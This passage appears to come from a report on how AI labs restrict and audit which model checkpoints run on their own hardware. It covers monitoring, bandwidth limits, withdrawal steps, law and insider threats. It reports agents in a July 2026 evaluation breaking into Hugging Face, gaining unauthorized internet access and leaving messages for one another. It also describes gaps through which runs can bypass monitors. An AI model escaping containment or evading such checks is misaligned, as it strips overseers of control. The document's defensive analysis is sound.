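Even perfect accounts for each machine don't reveal an unapproved run inside an approved job. If a researcher has approval to use sixteen accelerators and the program loads a second, unapproved checkpoint, every accelerator-hour still matches an approved job. The key log shows the second checkpoint because the program needs its key, and the entry is the same whether the run lasts ten minutes or ten days. Accounting and key logs together still don't reveal an unencrypted copy inside an approved job, or an approved model that someone uses for the wrong purpose. The lab needs storage records and the fixed test questions to find the unencrypted copy, and it has to monitor what the model does to find the misuse.

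A lab should also measure how well its detection works. In its plan after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was adding tripwires based on deception and automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work. A suitable tripwire for checkpoints would be a decoy, a realistic-looking but unapproved file. No legitimate job should request its key, so almost any request deserves an investigation. A prober could start a harmless unapproved run on sixteen accelerators at a random time and record how long staff take to find it. Detecting all of 30 such runs would be encouraging, though a system that misses one in ten would still have about a 4 percent chance of finding all 30.

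### Limits on outgoing data

One of the security controls Anthropic introduced in 2025 limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights. Anthropic described this control as more specific to protecting weights than the others. The larger the model, the longer it takes to steal. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the limit, but at ten megabytes per second, for example, two terabytes of weights would take about 56 hours to leave, even if the thief used the whole allowance. Compressing the weights to one byte each would cut this to 28 hours. A thief who used only a tenth of the allowance to avoid attention would need 23 days for the full two terabytes.

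The bandwidth limit only slows the theft of weights, so someone or something still has to notice the transfer. Anthropic said its security systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested that weights were being copied out. It called the controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time, until stealing the weights before detection became very difficult even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems.

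The limit doesn't stop internal use, since only the answers have to leave the lab. If sixteen accelerators together produced 5,000 words a second, the answers would use about 30 kilobytes per second, or 0.3 percent of the example limit. The limit is also a weak defence against distillation, in which someone uses the model's answers to train an imitation elsewhere. Ten billion words of answers come to about 60 gigabytes, which could leave in 100 minutes.

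Anthropic found that introducing the limits also improved its detection and response indirectly, because it had to understand how data leaves its internal systems. Staff who know all the legitimate flows are more likely to notice a new one, such as a research machine that sends a little text to an unfamiliar address all night.

### OpenAI's monitoring since August 2026

Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents and many of its biggest reinforcement learning runs. According to OpenAI, those monitors did not run on the evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

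On 18 August, OpenAI set out broader rules that apply only to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models. For these models, it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all inference with tools, whatever its purpose.

Monitoring happens in stages. Small detectors called activation probes inspect the numbers the model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower checks that take more resources. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these checks as review by a model, investigation by an agent, further automated investigation and, finally, a human response. The later stages examine the monitored model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access,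 data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A run could therefore continue for an hour after detection even if OpenAI meets both targets. OpenAI published these targets without figures for how often it meets them. It is also working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

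The instruction to pause when in doubt is probably the biggest improvement. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network scanning in its research environment. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation whose agents later broke into Hugging Face, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. Under the August rule, if the case counted as serious, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the evaluation running.

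OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the test is fairly easy. During the investigation, the company used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed system includes those improvements, it is better prepared for this attack than for an unfamiliar one. The October account also lists simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat the system. These are better evidence of how well the monitoring would catch new problems.

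The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this overhead falls on internal research and that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. If a lab with 100,000 accelerators used 30,000 for monitored inference, the monitors would need another 6,000, or 6 percent of the fleet. If it used 5,000, they would need 1,000, or 1 percent. This is a lot of computing power for a safeguard, but the monitoring also catches approved models that misbehave, which reconciliation cannot do.

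Such monitoring can find an unapproved run only if the run passes through it. Someone who starts a model with a home-made program bypasses the probes and reviewers, so there is no alert. A lab can look for such runs by including monitoring records in its reconciliation. If a job has used restricted weights for an hour and the monitors have received nothing from it, either the job is idle or its safeguards are missing, and the accelerator readings will show which.

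### How many false alarms a lab can afford

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal sessions with its coding agents over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate red-teaming, and no real session reached the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can investigate properly, from about 200,000 sessions a day if the total was 30 million.

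A slightly less precise monitor would raise more false alarms than staff could handle. Suppose two of the 200,000 daily sessions are dangerous, the monitor catches 90 percent of dangerous sessions, and each false alarm takes someone half an hour to check.

| Harmless sessions that set off an alarm | False alarms a day | Staff hours a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
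| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 47% |

If a monitor wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions, it would raise 200 false alarms over 200,000 such sessions. With only two real cases to catch, more than 99 percent of its alarms would be false. Responders would soon expect every alarm to be false, and they would give the two real cases the same quick look as the other 200.

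Checking in stages makes the last row achievable. If a detector that uses little compute flags one harmless session in 100, and a more careful reviewer wrongly keeps one in 1,000 of those, two false alarms a day remain. The reviewer, which uses more compute, also has to check only about 1 percent of the sessions. The drawback is that both stages have to catch a dangerous session. If each stage catches 95 percent and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 90 percent. Two models of the same family may well make the same mistakes, and the second stage would then also wrongly keep more of the harmless sessions that the first one flagged.

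A false alarm also wastes more computing time when it stops a larger job. An hour's pause wastes 16 accelerator-hours for a small evaluation on 16 accelerators and 10,000 for a training run on 10,000. Responders will feel far more pressure to explain away an alarm about the training run, which is a good reason to have a fixed rule for pausing and to record every exception.

IT Brief UK also reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison leaves out anything too subtle for both them and the monitor. These figures also come from coding sessions and may not carry over to research evaluations, where models get stranger tasks and fewer restrictions.

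### Withdrawing a checkpoint

A lab follows much the same steps to withdraw a checkpoint whether someone has used it without approval or an approved model has turned out to be dangerous.

1. Mark the approval record as withdrawn, so that admission control refuses new jobs, and cancel any permits that let training runs restart without a new check.
2. Stop every job that is using the checkpoint, and preserve the logs.
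3. Lock the storage that holds the weights.
4. Have the key service refuse to release the data key.
5. Trace the derived checkpoints and decide which of them to stop.
6. Search for stray copies, including on the machines' own disks.
7. Set the terms on which anyone may run the checkpoint again.

The first step has to come before the second because many clusters automatically restart a job that stops unexpectedly. A cluster can accept a permit without contacting the checker, so the lab has to send each cluster a cancellation.

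"Revoking" a key can mean refusing to release it or destroying it. Destroying every copy of the key makes all encrypted copies of the checkpoint unreadable at once, including those the lab has forgotten about. But this is irreversible, and investigators lose the model too, so refusing to release the key is the better first response.

A lab can trace derived checkpoints quickly if its provenance records are complete. If staff made 20 variants of a model and five more from each of those, a search of the registry can list all 120 descendants in seconds. Without those records, someone has to ask every team what it has built. The lab should stop all the descendants by default and let their owners argue for exceptions, because fine-tuning may have left the original fault in place. It should also check earlier checkpoints from the same training run, which may have the fault too if it arose during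 training.

Searching for copies is slower. With 64 streams that each read two gigabytes per second, computing digests for ten petabytes of storage takes about 22 hours, and matching digests finds only exact copies. To find a copy that someone saved in another format or fine-tuned slightly, the lab can compare a sample of the numbers in each large file with the original, since light fine-tuning leaves most of them nearly unchanged. Neither method works on a copy that someone has encrypted with their own key, which the lab can see only as a very large, unexplained file.

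### How OpenAI withdrew a model family in July 2026

The model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. On 20 July, the day after a security alert, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in. It first stopped the evaluation the agents had been running and blocked it from restarting. It also paused inference with its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. These measures applied to a task and a type of work rather than to a particular model, so they did not by themselves withdraw the research model.

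OpenAI says that by 23 July all workloads involving the model's family "were reported shut down" and it had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives. Some related work had evidently continued for two days after the reported shutdown, though OpenAI may have defined related work more broadly on the 25th.

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted it from research access. The next day, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it described as "low-traffic". The public statement referred to a single model, so it may have been accurate, but readers could have wrongly concluded from it that the whole family was offline.

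OpenAI therefore took nine days after making the link to shut down the last checkpoint it reported, during an emergency that involved teams from across the company. The first search could have missed a checkpoint with little traffic. If the checkpoint occupied sixteen accelerators, it would have used 2,304 accelerator-hours between 23 and 29 July, less than a fifth of one day's unexplained time in the example accounts. The accelerators would have been nearly idle for most of that time. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real numbers.

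Two records would have made the search easier. Accelerator memory readings would have shown a loaded model even if it was answering few questions. A log of decryption keys would have listed every job that had received a key for any checkpoint in the family, and staff could have crossed off each job as it ended. According to OpenAI's public update, the company encrypted the model only after the incident, so there may have been no such log.

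OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began rekeying. It did not claim to have found every copy. It deserves credit for publishing the July 29 discovery, since no outsider would otherwise have known about it.

OpenAI has since been developing tools to find and halt evaluations across all its systems by workload, type of agent or evaluation task, which would speed up the response to a misbehaving evaluation. But to withdraw a checkpoint, a lab needs to find jobs by the weights they have loaded, and by the parents and descendants of those weights. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether "type of agent" covers this. A lab with a tool that did could also avoid some of the wider pauses. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to frontier research.

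### Access for investigators and terms for restarting

Withdrawing a checkpoint completely can make it harder to find out what went wrong. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked largely from about 1,300 transcripts. METR reported that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The investigators could not test whether the model would act the same way in a similar situation, or examine its internal computations. A lab can avoid this by keeping one encrypted copy for investigation, under an approval as narrow as one for a helpful-only model and with no access to real credentials.

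The terms for restarting should require an explanation of the failure as well as a repair. An incident at OpenAI in July shows the risk of restarting after a repair alone. After agents had taken over an internal software service, the company opened a security incident on 5 July, blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to reach the internet. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and getting unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people leading the July response did not know how significant this was.

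OpenAI was more careful the second time, deciding on each workload separately and setting conditions on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first and promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. By late October, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company had used its strongest models to search for ways out of the strengthened environments.

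Stopping a model should be easier than restarting it. Any responder on duty should be able to act alone to stop one, because a mistaken stop loses a few hours of computing. A restart should need a new approval record, signed like any other. The record should include the cause of the failure, the new test that would have caught it, and the derived checkpoints the approval covers. The old record should stay in the log, marked as withdrawn, so that nobody can reinstate it by mistake.

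## What labs have committed to, what the law requires and how to check it

Outsiders must rely mostly on a lab's published documents to tell whether it restricts its own computers to approved model checkpoints. These documents mix promises, plans and descriptions of what the lab was doing at a particular time. Anyone who later has to judge whether the lab broke its word needs to distinguish between them.

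### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating the security of model weights has five levels and comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues. Each level corresponds to the strongest attackers a lab should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
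| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable agencies, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for AI data centres. It defines that level only as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

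The scale measures resistance to theft, so it covers unapproved runs only in part. Insiders first appear at SL3, so a lab claiming SL2 makes no claim about its own staff. Some measures that Nevo and colleagues recommend would also hinder internal runs, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people read them. Limits on outgoing data matter a great deal at the higher levels but would not hinder internal runs. A lab could in principle withstand a foreign intelligence service and still have no list of the checkpoints its staff may run.

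A security level for model weights doesn't apply to the training methods and design know-how used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for that knowledge, some of which can leak in a short conversation.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said they do

A company's statements can be commitments, descriptions of practice or goals, which are easy to confuse. A commitment is a promise to do something, and others can later find the company in breach of it. A description of practice covers what the company was doing when it published the description, and it may have stopped since. A goal is a target the company allows itself to miss.

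Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, contains all of these. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Since February 2026, the policy has instead separated Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone. According to those recommendations, a good safety argument would probably include "monitoring and/or restricting AI behavior and usage internally."

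Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under the policy, when a report describes a safeguard, the company commits either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy deviations. A description in a Risk Report therefore carries more weight than one in a blog post, because outsiders can at least expect an explanation if the practice changes.

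| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint inventory | No promise of a register. Goal: central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027 | No register mentioned in its accounts of Astra or the July incident |
| Multi-party access to weights | Practice, described in 2025. Commitment to protections at least as strong, though details may change | Practice, described in 2024 |
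| Encryption of checkpoints | No specific promise in the policy | Practice, for Astra |
| Enforcement of what may run | Practice, unfinished: controls against running agents with weaker safeguards by accident | Practice: paused Astra jobs that did not comply |
| Monitoring of internal use | Practice: covers most internal use of agents. Goal: AI analysis of the central records by 1 January 2027 | Company rule: all Astra inference with tools |
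| Outside audit | Commitment: yearly review of procedure. Pledge to the White House: an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | The same White House pledge |

Most of the table consists of practices and goals, but some of the goals are ambitious. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets, describes an "eyes on everything" state in which the company would keep records of its development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. The policy states that roadmap goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic has moved one roadmap security deadline from May to September 2026 to free resources for other security work. It published the change and the reason, which is more useful to outsiders than letting the deadline pass without comment.

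The scope of the Risk Reports is a bigger limitation. They cover every publicly deployed model, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in earlier reports. Any internal model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this test. These criteria are sensible for choosing a few models to study closely, but they leave out thousands of checkpoints that a registry would have to include.

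The other large developers wrote their 2025 frameworks mainly in terms of attackers and outcomes. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommended a RAND security level for each dangerous capability and extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Microsoft aimed to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and against insiders. xAI promised enough security to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical model information. Meta said it would limit access to a model to a small number of experts once the model reached the critical threshold. None of these commitments requires a checkpoint registry. Companies revise such frameworks often, so an auditor should compare the current editions with the six controls in the table before concluding that any of the four omits them.

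### Promises to refuse unapproved checkpoints

Neither Anthropic, in its policy, nor OpenAI, in its published accounts of its internal safeguards, promises that its clusters will refuse jobs that use unapproved checkpoints, though both companies have built systems that come close to doing this.

Anthropic described the nearest equivalent in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026. It said it was building controls on internal inference to prevent employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations" than its new ones. These controls could well include an automatic check before a model starts. But the claim covers only honest mistakes, and it concerns the safeguards around an agent, so the controls may not restrict which checkpoint the agent runs on.

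In a second project, Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its production inference systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, meaning the text that passes between its models and other internal systems. The signatures have already caught one rare, harmless error. If the prototype becomes a standard tool, an auditor could pick an answer from last month and find out which checkpoint produced it. This would catch a server that someone had secretly switched to other weights, but it would not reveal a model that someone ran on a server they had set up themselves outside the system, unless other systems refused to accept unsigned text.

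Anthropic's older plans include a non-binding list of future security controls, published in October 2024. One was "binary authorization" on every endpoint, which would let only approved software run there. Despite the similar name, this differs from restricting checkpoints because it checks programs, not the weights they load, and endpoints are mainly employees' own computers. The list also included decoy weight files and researcher tools that give no direct access to weights, both of which would do more against unapproved runs.

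OpenAI requires evaluations before staff can use Astra, but it hasn't said whether its systems enforce this or it relies on people to comply. Google's 2024 aim of checking all its models against expected signing keys is the closest of these to admission control for weights. But this was only an aim, and a model can have a valid signature without being currently approved.

Labs may have stronger controls than they publish. But an attacker would learn very little from a promise to refuse unapproved checkpoints, and it would be one of the easier security promises for an outsider to test.

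### What the law requires for internal use

Legislators wrote most AI rules with products in mind. None of the three main laws requires a lab to approve individual checkpoints, but they impose duties that a registry would help a lab meet.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use most directly. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company

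- reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company;
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders.

The company must also send summaries of its assessments of internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.

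An unapproved run usually neither modifies the weights nor transfers them out of the company, so the security item fits theft and tampering better than misuse of the lab's own machines. The item on internal use is broader. The law defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, wording that Anthropic (2026) repeated in its proposal for federal legislation. But the harm must involve more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A researcher trying an untested checkpoint on sixteen accelerators will rarely cause harm on that scale.

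The same is true of the duty to report incidents, normally within 15 days. Unauthorized access to weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under these definitions, a lab could find dozens of unapproved runs in a year without having to report any of them.

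SB 53 works mainly by holding a lab to its published framework. If a lab wrote there that its clusters refuse unregistered checkpoints and they didn't, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That gives the lab's lawyers a good reason to prefer vaguer wording. An auditor also has to find the right document, because the framework the law enforces may not be the lab's best-known safety policy. Anthropic, for example, says it addresses SB 53's specific definitions in separate compliance frameworks.

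New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including the duty to publish a framework, but it generally gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about the controls. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The Code's security measures for unreleased weights include keeping a register of all devices and locations that store them, encrypting them in storage and in transit, and decrypting them only into temporary memory for legitimate use. The measures also include explicitly authorizing the software and people that may access the weights, with an audit at least every six months. Signatories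 can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

These measures resemble the controls a lab needs to restrict its own runs, but the Code's register lists where copies of a model are stored, not what they may be used for. A lab could know where every copy is and still let an authorized program run any of them for any purpose. A checkpoint registry lists permitted uses, and a lab that builds one could meet both needs by adding storage locations to it.

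The AI Act applies mainly to models that a company places on the market. Under its preamble, a company's use of its own model doesn't count as placing it on the market if the use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. A research model that a lab never releases may or may not count, depending on what staff do with it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's whole General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

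### Auditors by the end of December

The US Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so at the federal level the labs have only made voluntary pledges. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord with President Trump in September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft did not sign it.

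The accord had no dates until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has now agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors' work has no deadline.

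A company could meet the December date by signing a contract. The January standards matter more here because they could naturally include restrictions on what runs on a lab's own machines, though the published commitments leave that decision to each company. If an auditor has any influence over the scope, checkpoint control is a good early choice, since a competent team could test it in weeks and most results would be a plain yes or no.

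### What METR could and could not establish at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how much an outside review depends on access. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Anthropic had called this risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

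The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

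Jurkovic and colleagues could make that last finding only because they had the internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on that document, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but could not watch a monitor work or look up a job. Their agreement that risk was low is also little evidence that Anthropic controls what runs on its machines, because a lab with weak controls and models of limited ability would get the same verdict. The verdict will stop being valid as the models improve.

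Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR said its conclusions did not change during the company's checks. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers would have no way of knowing about a review it had vetoed.

Under new terms that took effect on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Reviewers with that access might be able to sample jobs and logs directly.

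Auditors may not be able to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive private data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An auditor of checkpoint control should be able to publish much more, because knowing how many clusters refused a test job wouldn't help another developer train a better model.

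Better access also led to a sharper disagreement. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

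Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold. The last report came out on 14 August, so the next is due by about mid-February 2027. If it covers such a model, at least one outside reviewer must receive each section, redacted only as needed to comply with legal prohibitions or maintain the company's legal rights. Anthropic may split the sections among several reviewers, so possibly none of them will see the whole report. Reviewing organisations cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's yearly outside review is a weaker check for this purpose because it covers whether Anthropic followed its own procedures and explicitly excludes how well its safeguards worked.

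METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closest to addressing unapproved runs. It was a pilot assessment of rogue deployment risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Four competitors took part, which suggests that an outside audit of checkpoint control across several labs is feasible.

### The documents an auditor should request

An audit of checkpoint control needs documents, a live test and a sample of past jobs. The documents come first because the auditor needs to know which machines and jobs exist before running the test or choosing the sample.

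| Document | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| A list of every machine that could run a model | Machines that no enforcing control plane covers |
| The checkpoint registry, with expired and withdrawn records | Missing signatures, and approvals dated after the first run |
| The admission rules and their change history | Periods when a cluster only logged violations or failed open |
| Accounts that can change the rules, the key policy or the logs | One person who can change two of them |
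| All jobs and key releases for the last 90 days | Entries in one list with no match in the other |
| Every use of emergency access | Jobs that outlived their grant |
| Current exceptions to the rule | Old exceptions that nobody has reviewed |

The first list is probably the hardest to complete. A speaker in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although labs were moving away from this. The auditor should compare the lab's list with records that other departments keep for their own reasons, such as purchase orders, cloud bills and power bills. The lab should explain any rack of accelerators that appears on an invoice but not on the list.

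### Submitting an unregistered checkpoint to every cluster

In the live test, the auditor creates a small model with random weights, which can do nothing useful or harmful, saves it in the lab's normal format and leaves it out of the registry. A researcher then submits an ordinary job with this checkpoint to each cluster. Every cluster should refuse the job, log the refusal and give the right reason.

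A refusal alone doesn't show that the registry check works, because the cluster might have rejected the job for another reason, such as a misspelled setting. The auditor should also submit an identical job with a second random model that the lab has registered for the test. If the cluster accepts the registered model and refuses the unregistered one, registration explains the difference. Three more jobs are worth adding: one with a registered checkpoint whose approval has expired, one with a current approval for the wrong purpose, and one that declares the registered model but tries to load the unregistered one after it starts. Admission control may accept the last job because its request is valid, but storage or the key service should then stop it from reading the unregistered model's weights.

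The auditor should test every cluster. If 19 of a lab's 20 clusters block a test job that runs an unapproved model, the lab has still failed, because anyone who wants to run an unapproved model can use the other cluster. The auditor should report this result as one open cluster, not as a 95 percent pass rate.

A senior security officer has to authorise the test, but the people who run the clusters should not know the date, or they might fix the rules only for the test. A check that works only most of the time could pass a single test, so the lab should repeat the test at random times. Once the lab has written the test job, a scheduler can submit it every day with almost no extra effort.

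### Sampling past jobs

The live test shows whether the clusters currently refuse a job. To find out what has been running, the auditor draws a random sample from the job list and checks each job against the approval record that was current when it ran.

Suppose a proportion *p* of all jobs had no valid approval. The chance that *n* randomly chosen jobs all had valid approval is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 percent and *n* at 300, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. So if an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen jobs and finds that all had valid approval, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of all jobs lacked it.

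| Jobs sampled | Unapproved jobs found | True rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

At 20 minutes per job, checking 300 jobs takes 100 hours, which is feasible. A limit of 1 percent is not very reassuring, though, because a lab that runs 10,000 jobs a day could still be running almost 100 unapproved ones. Software can compare the digests and dates for all the jobs, so the auditor's time is better spent on what software can't judge, such as whether a job did what its stated purpose allowed.

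A purely random sample can also miss a small cluster. If an old cluster runs 50 of the 10,000 daily jobs, a sample of 300 has about a 22 percent chance of including none of them. The auditor should draw a separate sample from each cluster, and another from the jobs that used the most capable models. The lab should hand over a digest of the complete job list before the auditor chooses any numbers, so that nobody can remove a job afterwards.

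What the auditor checks for each job matters as much as the number of jobs. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but according to The Next Web, the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. An audit that checked only which model was running could have passed all 133 million of those conversations. If the auditor had also asked for evidence that the filters had run, a random sample of 300 conversations would probably have exposed the problem in any month, even if the contractors' conversations made up only 1 percent of the model's traffic.

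All of this assumes that the job list is complete, but a program started directly on a machine does not appear in it. To test the assumption, the auditor can pick a random accelerator and a random minute, read the accelerator's memory use and power draw from records that the cluster administrators do not control, and check which listed job was using it. If 300 such readings all match a listed job or an idle chip, unlisted work takes up less than 1 percent of accelerator time, with the same 95 percent confidence. In a fleet of 100,000, that could still be nearly 1,000 accelerators, enough to run about 62 copies of a model that needs 16. Ruling out even one copy that ran throughout the period would take about 18,700 readings, so the auditor should have software do the matching and investigate only the readings that match nothing.

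## Testing the controls against insiders

An audit mostly shows whether the controls work when nobody with inside knowledge is trying to get around them. Insiders know which cluster is old and which approver never reads the request, and some of them maintain the controls. If a lab has built everything described so far, including a key service that independently checks approvals and a log whose latest digests are stored elsewhere, how well the controls hold up against an insider depends on that person's job.

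| Insider | What stops them | What only records them | What they can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with ordinary access | Admission control, storage and the key service | Monitoring, if they use an approved model for the wrong purpose | Safeguards inside programs they write |
| Cluster administrator | The key service, if it requires attestation | Power meters and the key log | Admission rules in the cluster's database, job records |
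| Security team member who holds keys or edits rules | A second person's approval of each change | The tamper-evident log | Alerts in their care |
| Senior executive | Nothing, unless someone they can't overrule has to sign | The approval record and the log | Any control, by ordering the people who run it |

The controls work best against the researcher. If the researcher's program requests a checkpoint it isn't approved to use, it gets no key. The researcher can still misuse an approved job. During an approved fine-tuning run, the new weights are in accelerator memory before the registry has an entry for them, and the researcher's code can query them there. The lab can't prevent this, but it can monitor for it if the monitoring doesn't depend on code the researcher can edit.

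If a cluster administrator deletes the admission rule, an unapproved job can start but can't decrypt anything. This protection is weaker on training clusters without confidential computing, where an administrator can read weights that an approved job has already decrypted. On those clusters, the lab has to rely on records, which are useful only if they come from systems the administrator doesn't run.

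The security team member needs a colleague's approval to change a rule or the key policy, but may not need to change either. If they also investigate alerts, they can mark an alert about their own run as a false alarm. A different team should therefore recheck a random sample of closed alerts. If that team rechecks one in ten and a run sets off 20 alerts, it has an 88 percent chance of rechecking at least one of them.

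An executive probably has no account on the cluster and doesn't need one, because other people will carry out the order.

### The insiders that Anthropic's standard left out

Anthropic has stated in writing that its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard was not meant to stop certain insiders. The company first applied the standard to a model in May 2025 and said the controls primarily targeted sophisticated attackers without state backing.

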